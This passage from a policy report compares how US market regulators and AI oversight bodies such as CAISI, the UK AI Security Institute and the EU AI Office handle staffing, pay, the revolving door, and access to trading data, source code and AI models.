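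The US government is moving AI testers closer to political leaders. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to the White House science and cybersecurity directors. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

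Supporters think the reported White House arrangement could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. They have some reason for concern, since ABC News reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. That was before the reported move, so the move may not be the cause. Still, managers at the CFTC, an independent commission, halted publication within days of one complaint. A body that reports to the president's staff has even less protection, unless a law or a published policy commits it to releasing its results.

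### Embedded and pooled teams for AI work

An AI oversight body has to decide whether to give each team its own engineers or have teams share a central group. The AI Security Institute does some of both. On its job board, it advertised for a senior software engineer on the chemical and biological team and an engineering lead on the team that studies how AI influences people. It also invited applications to a separate core technology team.

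This mixture makes sense for testing. An engineer who works with biologists every day learns which of a model's answers would help someone make a weapon and which merely sound alarming. But every team needs much the same software to run a model thousands of times and store the results, and building it separately for each would be wasteful. Statisticians may also be better in a central group, because they can question a team's conclusions more easily if they don't report to its leader.

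A small body has less choice. Suppose it has 30 technical staff in six teams, one for each kind of risk. Giving every team its own infrastructure engineer and statistician would use 12 of the 30, leaving three subject specialists per team. A shared group of five could probably do most of that support work and free seven people for testing. CAISSI is probably closer to this position than the British institute.

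Engineers need to work more closely with lawyers on enforcement, even in a small office. A lawyer who asks a developer for "all safety testing records" may receive thousands of files without the one that matters. An engineer on the same team could name the logs and test settings to request, much as the SEC's specialists help investigators decide which trades to examine. The California Attorney General would do better to start with one or two engineers working directly on cases than with a central technology office that handles such requests along with the department's other work.

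## Pay limits, departures and moves to industry

People who can analyze a trading program or test an AI model can usually earn more at a private firm than at the public body that oversees the firm. Largely for this reason, the SEC lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000. Congress responded by letting the SEC and the CFTC pay more than most federal agencies, and turnover at the SEC fell. But in 2025 the SEC lost almost a fifth of its staff, most of them after the government offered them money to leave.

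### Pay parity at the SEC and the CFTC

The General Schedule sets the pay of most professional staff in the US government. It has 15 grades with ten steps in each, plus a supplement that depends on location, and it caps pay at $197,200 in 2026. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress let several bank regulators set their own pay so that they could compete for staff, but the SEC stayed on the General Schedule.

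SEC officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that their staff often earned 50% less than people in comparable private jobs, and 18% to 39% less than those at other federal financial regulators. GAO's report, *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001), put average turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners at 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate for similar federal jobs. The SEC had 280 unfilled posts in 2001.

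GAO also surveyed current and former staff. Of those who had left, 78% said pay was a somewhat or very important reason, and 57% said the same of their chances of promotion. About 31% of the SEC's permanent posts were in grade 14 but only 12% were in the top grade, 15, so many experienced people had little prospect of promotion or the raise that came with it. Most staff liked the job itself. One wrote that they loved it and would leave only because they would eventually have to repay their law school loans.

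In January 2002 Congress gave the SEC pay parity, the legal authority to pay above the general federal scale, in line with other financial regulators. In March, GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) warned that the SEC had no funding for the higher salaries, so staff would see little relief in the short term. Congress approved a large budget increase the following year. The CFTC had received the same pay authority in the May 2002 farm bill.

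The SEC's turnover fell from 15% in fiscal 2000 to 7.5% in fiscal 2005, according to GAO. Higher pay probably contributed, but other things changed too. The SEC got enough money to hire hundreds more people, and Congress let it hire accountants, examiners and attorneys faster. The stock market boom had also ended, so law firms and banks were probably making fewer tempting offers. A fair test of pay alone would compare the SEC with a similar agency whose pay stayed the same.

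Even full pay parity with bank regulators left the SEC well behind private employers. SEC employees who earned 18% to 39% less than bank regulators' staff would need raises of 22% to 64% to catch up. If they had earned half a private salary, those raises would bring them to between 61% and 82% of it. These figures describe the SEC's staff in general. The gap is probably wider for quantitative staff, because trading firms also pay them bonuses that depend on profits.

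### The departures of 2025

Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, the share of staff who left the SEC's main divisions each year ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. The highest figures were partly due to student trainees whose appointments expired. In fiscal 2025 the share jumped to 15.3%, about the rate that alarmed Congress in 2001, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

This time pay was not the main cause. In January 2025 the new administration offered federal employees "deferred resignation", under which they would stop work within weeks but stay on the payroll until 30 September. In February the president ordered agencies to prepare for large staff cuts, and the SEC offered early retirement and payments for leaving. Across the agency, 599 people took one of these offers and another 272 left in other ways. These 871 departures were about 18% of the workforce. The SEC had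 kept most hiring frozen since late 2023, so it replaced few of them. By January 2026 it had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014.

| Division or office | Staff in October 2024 | Left in fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Management | 219 | 53 | 24% |
| Trading and Markets | 276 | 60 | 22% |
| Enforcement | 1,305 | 235 | 18% |
| Information Technology | 209 | 34 | 16% |
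| Examinations | 1,079 | 150 | 14% |
| Corporation Finance | 429 | 58 | 14% |
| Economic and Risk Analysis | 191 | 23 | 12% |
| Whole agency | 4,907 | 871 | 18% |

Trading and Markets, which once housed Berman's analytics office, lost more than a fifth of its staff. The economists and data scientists in Economic and Risk Analysis left at a lower rate. In September 2025 the SEC made a second offer to everyone in Information Technology and to most supervisors elsewhere, and another 42 people left.

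Employees with 20 or more years at the SEC were overrepresented among those who accepted the offers, since long service made them eligible for early retirement. The Division of Investment Management reported that it had lost expertise in writing rules and in the Investment Company Act of 1940, the main law on investment funds. GAO interviewed 61 employees in May and June 2025, and 33 of them said that colleagues who left had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. One said the agency had many "single points of failure", and another said that people who accepted deferred resignation had left within seven days. A supervisor said their team's target for reviewing company disclosures had dropped by 20%. The 61 employees were not a statistical sample, and they spoke too soon after the departures to know the full effect.

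An SEC spokesperson told Bloomberg (2026) that the agency had the staff it needed and that the departures had "created opportunities for new talent." But hiring was slow. By July 2025 the SEC had asked for permission to fill only 18 posts during the freeze, half of them two-year accounting fellowships. In December 2025 it drew up a plan that identified posts it might fill.

Pay parity did not protect the SEC from a political decision to shrink it. Higher salaries make outside offers less tempting, but in 2025 the government was paying people to leave. A small AI oversight body would be more exposed than the SEC. If 18% of a staff of 40 left, it would lose seven people, one of whom might be the only person who knew how a particular test worked. The cheapest protection is to have at least two people who can run each important system, and to write down how it works before anyone resigns.

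### Whether staff go easy on future employers

Higher pay also matters because of where staff go next. Critics of the "revolving door" between regulators and industry argue that an official who hopes for a job at a firm will avoid upsetting it, and that former officials get favors from their old colleagues. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, makes this case against the SEC in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), which describes former employees who routinely helped companies influence the agency's rules, counter its investigations and win exemptions from the law.

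The opposing argument is that firms want to hire people who know the subject and are good at their work. If so, an SEC lawyer who hopes to leave has good reason to bring strong cases, because a future employer will notice them.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes*, tested both arguments on 336 SEC trial lawyers and 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. An earlier draft, deHaan, Koh and colleagues' *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), explains the method in detail. About 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms by the time the researchers finished collecting data, and 58% were still at the SEC. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC had charged the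 company's chief executive. They did not count wins, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while at the SEC than the other lawyers studied. The researchers ranked law firms by how many of these defense cases they handled. In the draft, cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile, rather than in the middle of the ranking, had 28% higher damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve a charge against the chief executive. But the published study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending law firm employed more former SEC lawyers.

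The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to file. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could instead recommend filing no case, which would be harder to detect because the SEC does not release the names of people it investigated but did not charge. The researchers tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop. They found no sign of leniency there either, which is useful but indirect evidence. In the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, POGO's Michael Smallberg said he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

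There is better evidence of favors after people leave. SEC staff often send companies "comment letters" that question something in their filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers to respond had about 32% lower odds of amending the filing than companies that used other lawyers. The result came mainly from lawyers who had left the SEC recently. The researchers took this as a sign that personal contacts mattered, though recent leavers also know more about what the staff currently look for. These results do not contradict the study of trial lawyers, because someone could be a tough lawyer at the SEC and then profit from their contacts after leaving.

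A third study looked at how officials respond to limits on their next job. Federal law bars senior employees from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, and for many staff the ban applies only if their salary exceeds a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined 23 million yearly records of federal employees, according to LeBow College of Business' *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023). At 13 agencies, including the SEC and the CFTC, they found far more people just below the threshold than just above it. At the CFTC, 23.5% of employees stayed below the threshold by giving up about $7,000 a year.

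This shows that many officials value the option to leave. The paper also argues that it makes agencies lenient, because those 13 agencies issued 51% fewer regulations than others. That argument is weaker, since a financial regulator differs from the Department of Transportation in many ways besides its staff's career plans, and an agency can be strict with only a few rules. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research inconclusive on whether the revolving door had weakened SEC enforcement, and it still largely is.

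### Promotion inside the agency

An agency can also motivate staff with the prospect of promotion. Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, matched 1,914 SEC attorneys to 3,178 court cases that the agency filed from 2002 to 2017. He calculated how much each attorney's pay would rise on promotion to the next grade, which averaged 23%. Attorneys with large potential raises (the 90th percentile) were 11 percentage points more likely to bring a case than those with small ones (the 10th percentile). They also brought more complex cases and more cases about serious fraud.

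The SEC may have given its best attorneys the most to gain from promotion. Its move to a new pay system in 2002 allowed a partial check. The SEC rounded each salary up to the nearest step on the new scale, so the size of the raise depended on how far the old salary was from that step, not on ability. A bigger raise left an attorney with less to gain from the next promotion. Using only these accidental differences, Kalmenovitz again found that attorneys with more to gain brought more cases, though the test covered a small part of the sample.

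The final version appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2021. LeBow College of Business' *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2022) reports that attorneys who had filed a case had a 58.1% chance of promotion, compared with 46.4% for those who had not. Staff who need cases for promotion may bring weak ones. Kalmenovitz's finding about serious fraud is reassuring on this point, but an AI body that promoted testers for the number of flaws they found could easily end up with many reports of trivial flaws.

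Raising everyone's pay may help an agency keep staff but may not motivate them to work harder. In 2002 the SEC planned to make merit and performance a substantial part of its new pay system. By 2020 it was rating every employee either "accomplished performer" or "unacceptable", and 43 of the 61 people GAO interviewed said the ratings did not distinguish meaningfully between employees. The SEC planned to replace this rating system from October 2026.

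### Pay at the AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 across five levels, according to its *Expression of Interest*. This pay combines an ordinary civil service base salary with a "technical allowance." At the top level the allowance is £70,395, almost half of the total. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

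CAISI offered salaries of $121,785 to $197,200 in early 2026, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. NIST, its parent agency, has its own performance-based pay system, but the top of this range equals the General Schedule's limit. The EU AI Office pays staff on the European Commission's standard grades.

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical jobs at the British and EU bodies, at METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and at the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies paid $241,000 to $422,000. The table adds CAISI and shows the companies' pay as a multiple of each organization's.

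| Organization | Base pay for technical staff | Ratio at the low end | Ratio at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| CAISI | $122,000–$197,000 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The company figures come from salaries reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, so they are approximate. They exclude shares, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company. Even without shares, some jobs paid more than $724,000. CAISI's true ratio is probably higher, because it competes with offices in San Francisco, where salaries tend to exceed those in Europe. The EU's ratio is somewhat better than it looks, because EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries.

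The British institute and CAISI are therefore about as far behind private pay as the SEC was before pay parity, when private employers paid roughly twice as much and 15% of the SEC's key staff left in a year. The EU AI Office is much further behind, and it also pays less than other public bodies. The top of its pay range is 38% below the British institute's, almost the same as the widest gap that SEC officials reported with other financial regulators in 2001.

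Congress could give CAISI its own version of pay parity, but the SEC's experience in 2002 suggests that Congress would also need to fund the raises. Raising 40 salaries by $100,000 each would cost $4 million a year, two-fifths of CAISI's budget, and would still leave its staff well short of the highest salaries at AI companies. Getting close to the companies' base pay may be a more realistic aim, since METR, a nonprofit, has come within about 20% of it.

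### Other reasons to join, and fixed terms

The AI bodies also offer benefits that money does not easily buy. UK AISI's *Careers* page advertises early access to several companies' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from "product pressure" and opportunities to publish. An engineer at one developer would rarely have access to a rival's unreleased model. In *Why I joined AISI*, Geoffrey Irving gave a less personal reason for becoming the institute's chief scientist, writing that coordination is "important and under-resourced."

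Attractions like these help recruit people but may not keep them for long. SEC staff in 2001 mostly liked their work but still left. The institute's careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News.

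Working conditions can also offset a job's other attractions. The SEC ended routine remote work in 2025, and 20 of the 61 employees GAO interviewed thought this would make it harder to keep or attract staff. The British institute allows hybrid working and occasional remote work from abroad, which costs it little and sets it apart from US agencies.

Some government jobs end on a fixed date. CAISI advertised for a cybersecurity specialist whose appointment it could extend for up to four years without a new competition. The person hired might also have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. A four-year limit suits people who see the job as a period of public service, and it brings in people with recent experience. But staff who know they must leave will start looking for another job well before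 the end, and the most likely employer for a specialist in advanced AI is a company whose models they have tested.

### Secondments, shares and later jobs

A secondment lets a public body borrow someone who keeps their job elsewhere. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* reports that the British institute takes people on secondment and that Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance and other fields into government. It notes that secondments can build expertise but raise the same worries as the revolving door, especially when they are short. If secondees do all the difficult work, the public body learns little and will need more secondees. A secondee from an AI developer has a stronger conflict of interest than an official who might later apply there, because the secondee already knows who their next employer will be. They could build general testing software but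 should not test their employer's models or those of its rivals.

Shares cause a similar problem. CAISI's cybersecurity specialist would have to file a confidential financial statement within 30 days of starting and every year after. Federal law bars employees from working on matters that affect their investments, with exceptions for small holdings. An engineer with a large stake in their former AI company must therefore sell the shares, as Ian Hogarth did at the British institute, or avoid working on that company's models. There are perhaps a dozen leading developers, so avoiding even one would rule out a good part of the work.

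Rules on the jobs officials take after leaving tend to be narrow. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on clients' behalf for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise colleagues on how to deal with the agency. This ban probably doesn't cover CAISI's testers, because the salary threshold is about $197,000 in 2026, and most or all of them earn less. The EU's rules are broader. For two years after leaving, officials must tell their institution about any new job, and the institution can forbid work that conflicts with its interests.

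The usual argument against stricter rules on moving to industry is that they might deter applicants. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao estimated that doubling the federal restrictions would reduce the supply of government staff by only 0.14%. But that figure covers the whole federal workforce, and few federal employees have offers like those an AI specialist can get. A one-year ban on joining any AI developer would rule out most of the best-paid jobs in the field, and a public body that already pays half as much as those jobs could hardly impose one without paying former staff during that year.

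The reassuring evidence from the SEC may also not carry over to AI. The trial lawyers in the 2015 study left for law firms, which had no reason to resent a tough case against somebody else's client. An AI tester is more likely to join one of the companies they have tested. Finding a serious flaw would show that company how good the tester was, but it might also delay a release and annoy the people who make hiring decisions. The tester could also drop a promising line of inquiry unnoticed. An AI body could reduce that risk by requiring a second person to approve any decision to drop a finding, and by moving people off a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job there.

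## Legal powers over trading data and source code

Technical staff can analyze only the records the law lets them obtain. US market regulators have long had wide powers over trading records, and they extended those powers after the flash crash. They got much less access to source code, the instructions programmers write for a trading program. In 2015 the CFTC proposed to inspect that code without a subpoena, but it dropped the proposal in 2020.

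### From daily reports to subpoenas

Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC decide which records exchanges and brokers must keep, copy and report. The exchanges and FINRA have similar powers over their own members. The table shows how the SEC uses these and related powers.

| Route | What triggers it | What arrives | How fast | What the firm can contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
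| Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) | Every order | Each step in the order's life, with a coded customer number | By 8 a.m. the next trading day | The rule itself, in public comments or in court |
| Blue sheets | A request from a regulator | Completed trades, with the customer's name, address and taxpayer number | Within 10 business days | Very little |
| Large-trader identification | Trading 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times that in a month | A form describing the trader, then its trades on request | Trades come through the blue-sheet system | Whether it meets the threshold |
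| Books and records | A request, often by email | Records that the rules require the firm to keep | Depends on the request | The scope, mostly by negotiation |
| Subpoena | A formal investigation | Documents, code or testimony, including from people the SEC does not regulate | By a set date, or later if the recipient resists | Relevance and burden, before a federal judge |

The CAT is the largest standing report. As the SEC explained in its April 2026 concept release, regulators also get daily reports through the clearing houses, which settle trades. One of these reports lists large options positions by customer and account at the start and end of each day.

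Blue sheets began as paper questionnaires, and regulators and brokers moved them to an electronic format in the late 1980s. The SEC wrote the system into a rule in 2001. A broker's response must include the date the customer opened the account and the name of the customer's employer, which can help an investigator connect a trader to a company. A broker that ignores a request breaks the rule, so it has little basis for objecting.

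Large traders must identify themselves to the SEC, which gives each one a number. Traders give this number to their brokers, who include it in their blue sheets along with the time of each trade. This fills one of the gaps that slowed investigators in 2010, but only for large traders.

The system partly depends on brokers noticing customers who have not registered, but a broker sees only the trades it handles. If a fund bought 1.2 million shares through each of two brokers on the same day, it would pass the daily threshold without either broker knowing. The Financial Information Forum, an association of brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers, pointed out this weakness and suggested that the SEC use the CAT to find such traders instead. But in March 2026 the SEC let the industry remove large-trader numbers from the CAT to save money. A month later it asked the public whether the CAT could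 still be used to find these traders and whether to raise the thresholds fivefold.

Regulators can request books and records to get much of what the automated systems miss, including older trades. The exchanges and FINRA may now delete CAT data after five years, while brokers must keep some of their own records for six.

Subpoenas are slower because SEC staff first need a formal order of investigation. If the recipient refuses, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the recipient can argue there that the demand is irrelevant or too broad. None of the other routes normally lets a firm contest a particular request before a judge, and the dispute over source code came to center on this difference.

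### Removing personal data from the audit trail

Under the 2016 plan, the CAT would have held customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers in a database separate from their orders. A regulator could then have identified a trader without contacting a broker. The SEC removed this information in stages.

| Date | What the SEC removed | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security and taxpayer numbers, full birth dates, account numbers | Individuals |
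| February 2025 | Names, addresses, years of birth | Individuals with a US Social Security or taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | All remaining names, addresses and years of birth, plus employer identification numbers | Everyone, including foreign customers and companies |

The first two orders were exemptions, which the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) made permanent in January and extended to all customers. The order also required the industry to have the personal data already in the system deleted. The SEC had concluded in 2025 that the benefit of storing names no longer justified the risk, because attackers were becoming more sophisticated and regulators could get a name from a broker fairly easily.

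The CAT still gives each customer a coded identifier. A broker runs the customer's Social Security number through a hash function, a formula that always turns the same input into the same code but is hard to reverse. The broker then sends this code to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from other customer information. Software there transforms the code into the final identifier, which the broker never sees. The CAT attaches that identifier to the customer's orders. Two brokers with the same customer produce the same first code, so the customer gets the same final identifier at both.

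The Financial Information Forum warned that an attacker could reverse the first code. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possibilities. The attacker could hash every one and look up any stolen code in the resulting list. A modern graphics card could compute the hashes in seconds, and at 32 bytes per code the list would be about 32 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick.

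The Forum wanted the CAT to stop keeping the first codes in their current form. The exchanges and FINRA replied that the system needs them to recognize a returning customer. Without them, the software would assign a new identifier each time a broker reported the same person, and regulators could no longer follow anyone's trading. They added that only a few approved staff can get temporary access to the isolated database. The SEC accepted this answer. It is a reasonable defense of keeping some kind of code, but it depends on the database staying secure, because the code offers little protection once stolen.

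### What regulators kept and lost

Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers, which the SEC considers one of the CAT's main advances. To get the customer's name, they look up the account codes that brokers assigned to that customer and ask those brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* describes a new table for this lookup, part of a change that may save $13 million a year. Regulators who have someone's Social Security number can also use it to find that person's identifier.

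Staff can no longer match an order to a name immediately. Blue sheets contain neither the CAT's identifier nor the brokers' account codes, so staff cannot use them to make the match automatically and have to send the broker a separate request. This matters most when an investigator has hundreds of accounts to check and does not yet know which are important.

Companies are also harder to identify. The CAT had records of about 4.2 million US companies and other legal entities, and fewer than 1% of them had a legal entity identifier, a standard international code that anyone can look up. The rest had only employer identification numbers, which the January order removed. About a quarter of foreign entities had the international code.

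Removing personal data from the CAT has moved some of the risk to other records. The SEC expects regulators to rely more on blue sheets and manual requests, and the Forum noted that blue sheets carry Social Security numbers in plain text. A stolen batch of blue sheets would cover far fewer people than the old CAT database, but a thief could read the Social Security numbers without decoding them.

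Brokers and the SEC broadly agree on a better method, in which an official submits a list of account codes and receives only the matching names. SIFMA suggested running it through the CAT, while the Forum wanted FINRA to operate it and each regulator to store the answers it received. In March 2026 FINRA was still considering how to build it. The SEC could have saved investigators some manual work by requiring a working replacement before it removed the names.

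### The civil-liberties argument

The American Securities Association argues that the CAT's collection of personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. SIFMA told the SEC that some of its members were also worried about the coded identifier. Once an official connects it to a person, the official can follow that person's trading indefinitely without evidence of wrongdoing. Suspicion about one trade might expose years of the person's unrelated trading to the government.

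The SEC answered that the CAT would be much less useful without the identifier, and that its rules on security, access and logging are reasonably designed to prevent officials from using it for anything but regulation. The New York Stock Exchange wrote that the identifiers "pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk." That claim is too strong, because officials can connect an identifier to a name with one request to a broker.

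The SEC's answer deals with officials who search without a proper reason. It deals less well with SIFMA's example, in which an official has a good reason to identify someone but then sees much more than the investigation requires. The SEC could reduce that problem by limiting each search to particular dates and securities and requiring a supervisor to approve anything wider. These limits would make insider traders harder to find, because investigators often need to spot a pattern across many stocks over several years.

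Whether the Constitution limits the SEC's collection of trading records is a harder question. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment claim over the records their bank kept about them, which favors the SEC. In 2018 it declined to apply the same reasoning to long-term records of where a person's phone had been, because they revealed so much about the person's life. A complete trading history reveals less than those location records but more than a single bank statement. The SEC still treats the matter as open, and in April 2026 it asked the public whether even trading records without names raise privacy concerns.

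### Two breaches at the SEC

The SEC's own security record has strengthened the case against storing personal data. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports with the agency. Companies sometimes submit a test filing before the real one, and a software flaw let the hackers take thousands of these test filings, some containing unpublished earnings. The SEC disclosed the breach in September 2017, about two months before the exchanges were due to start reporting to the CAT. In 2019 it sued a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders, alleging that the traders had traded on the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

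The second breach came from an employee. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) describes a report by the SEC's inspector general that became public in July 2026. The employee, who has since retired, opened the enforcement division's case system from home, without permission, to look at an active investigation. She let her adult son view the screen and left the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025 and later sent other images privately, one of which showed the contact details of an SEC employee working on the case. Federal prosecutors declined to charge either the employee or her son.

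The American Securities Association said the incident proved its warnings about the CAT. The case system is separate from the CAT, so the incident does not show a flaw in the CAT's software. But the association has a point, because the CAT must support at least 3,000 users at once, and the more officials and contractors have a valid login, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. Encryption does not prevent misuse by authorized users.

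Removing names limits what a thief can learn about ordinary investors, but it would not have prevented either breach. The remaining CAT data would still be valuable to a rival trading firm, which might recognize a large fund from its pattern of orders, so the SEC still needs to check the access logs for unusual searches. In April it asked whether AI could help the CAT's operator and regulators do this.

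### The CFTC's attempt to inspect source code

Trading records show what a program did, but not always why. In a spoofing case, source code might show that a programmer wrote the program to cancel large orders before anyone could trade against them. Code can also show how a program would behave in conditions that have not yet occurred.

The CFTC published its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015. Besides requiring risk controls, it would have made trading firms keep their source code and show it to the agency under the ordinary recordkeeping rules. The law firm Cadwalader (2016) noted that staff could have asked for the code without a vote of the commissioners. When the CFTC discussed the proposal, Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo asked whether code, as a firm's intellectual property, should have stronger protection, such as a subpoena requirement.

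Trading firms wanted that protection. According to WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016), many of them argued that code obtained through a less formal procedure and stored on government servers would be vulnerable to cyberattack. The CFTC replied that the law already required it to protect confidential information. Neither side could have known that hackers were exploiting the SEC's EDGAR system that same year, because the SEC did not disclose the breach until the next.

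The firms also objected on principle. Walt Lukken, who led the Futures Industry Association (FIA), said code deserved "the same protections under the law as any other form of intellectual property," according to Mondaq's *FIA Rejects CFTC Proposal on Access to Source Code*. This argument is weakened by the fact that regulators already receive other valuable secrets without a subpoena, including every order a fund places. But code is more sensitive than a list of orders, because a competitor who obtained it might be able to copy the strategy and run it without having to guess how it works.

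The CFTC's supporters wanted human and automated traders to be treated the same. Timothy Massad, then its chairman, said that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines," according to FIA (2016). A regulator can question a human trader about an order, but when a program places the order, the closest equivalent may be to read its code.

### The 2016 revision

After two rounds of public comment and a staff roundtable, the CFTC published a revised proposal in November 2016. It would let staff get source code only through a subpoena or a "special call," a demand for information made without opening an enforcement investigation. Either would need a vote of the commissioners. A firm would have to trade an average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months before it had to register, which would bring in about 50 new firms, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Revisions to Proposed Reg AT*.

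The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, but it did not satisfy the industry. In a statement carried in Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns* (2016), the FIA said its members supported stronger risk controls but objected to the level of access to code. Giancarlo voted against the revision, arguing in a dissent on the CFTC's website that a commission vote only added a step before the agency took someone's property. The owner would still have no say, he wrote, and the special call would be "an end-run-around the subpoena process."

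Giancarlo was right that a subpoena differs from a commission vote mainly because it lets a firm make the agency justify its request to a judge. A vote would have stopped a careless or overeager employee, but the commissioners would still have been judging their own agency's request.

In a separate article, Markets Media reported that critics also complained that the CFTC had never explained why a subpoena was not enough. The agency could have answered that subpoenas suit investigations of suspected wrongdoing, but after the flash crash, officials needed to understand the behavior of firms that nobody had accused of anything. *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, 2016) connected the CFTC's interest in code to that event. In 2010 the staff had relied on long interviews with traders, and code could have helped them check what they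 heard.

It is less clear how much the CFTC would have learned from routine inspections. A program's behavior depends on its settings and the data it receives, as well as on its code. In 2012, Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a botched installation switched an old function back on. An inspector who read only the new code might have found nothing wrong. The CFTC would also have needed programmers who could read many firms' code, at a time when it had lost most of its visiting economists.

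### The withdrawal and the bills in Congress

The CFTC asked for comments by 24 January 2017, four days after a new president took office. Giancarlo became acting chairman that month and later chairman, and the agency never adopted the rule. In June 2020, under his successor, it withdrew Regulation AT and proposed three general principles in its place, which it adopted that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to put every electronic order through risk controls, and to promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. They don't give the CFTC any new access to a trading firm's code.

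In January 2017 the House of Representatives passed the Commodity End-User Relief Act, which would have required the CFTC to issue a subpoena before compelling a firm to produce trading code. Later that year Representative Sean Duffy introduced the Protection of Source Code Act, which would have put the same requirement on the SEC. Neither bill became law. Regulators are still expected to use a subpoena to obtain code, but more because the industry resisted and the CFTC retreated than because of any statute.

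US regulators receive a record of almost every order in stocks and listed options by the next morning, but they usually need a formal investigation to see the source code behind an order. Brokers had been handing over trading records for decades before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), so they fought mainly over its cost and the personal data in it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had no such precedent when it sought routine inspection of source code, the asset that many trading firms valued most.

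## What AI oversight bodies can require companies to show

The EU AI Office is the only public body overseeing advanced AI that can demand access to a model and seek a fine if the developer refuses. It can also demand source code, which the CFTC tried and failed to get from trading firms without a subpoena. California can require safety documents and incident reports, and New York will be able to from January 2027. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI get only what developers agree to share. US market regulators receive a record of orders every day, but none of these AI oversight bodies receives a comparable ongoing record of what AI systems do.

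### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. These companies have had to follow its rules since August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can begin with a request for information. It can ask for the technical and safety documents that the Act requires developers to write, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they comply, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Office states the purpose of each request and sets a deadline for it, so there is no standard response time like the ten business days for blue sheets. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for anything they leave out.

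If the documents are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model after consulting a board of member states. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The article mentions source code and access through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another.

In July the Commission set out the scope of this access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). A request can cover the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behavior), the computers that host it, and every kind of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers tried. If it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with developers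 over at least the previous 12 months.

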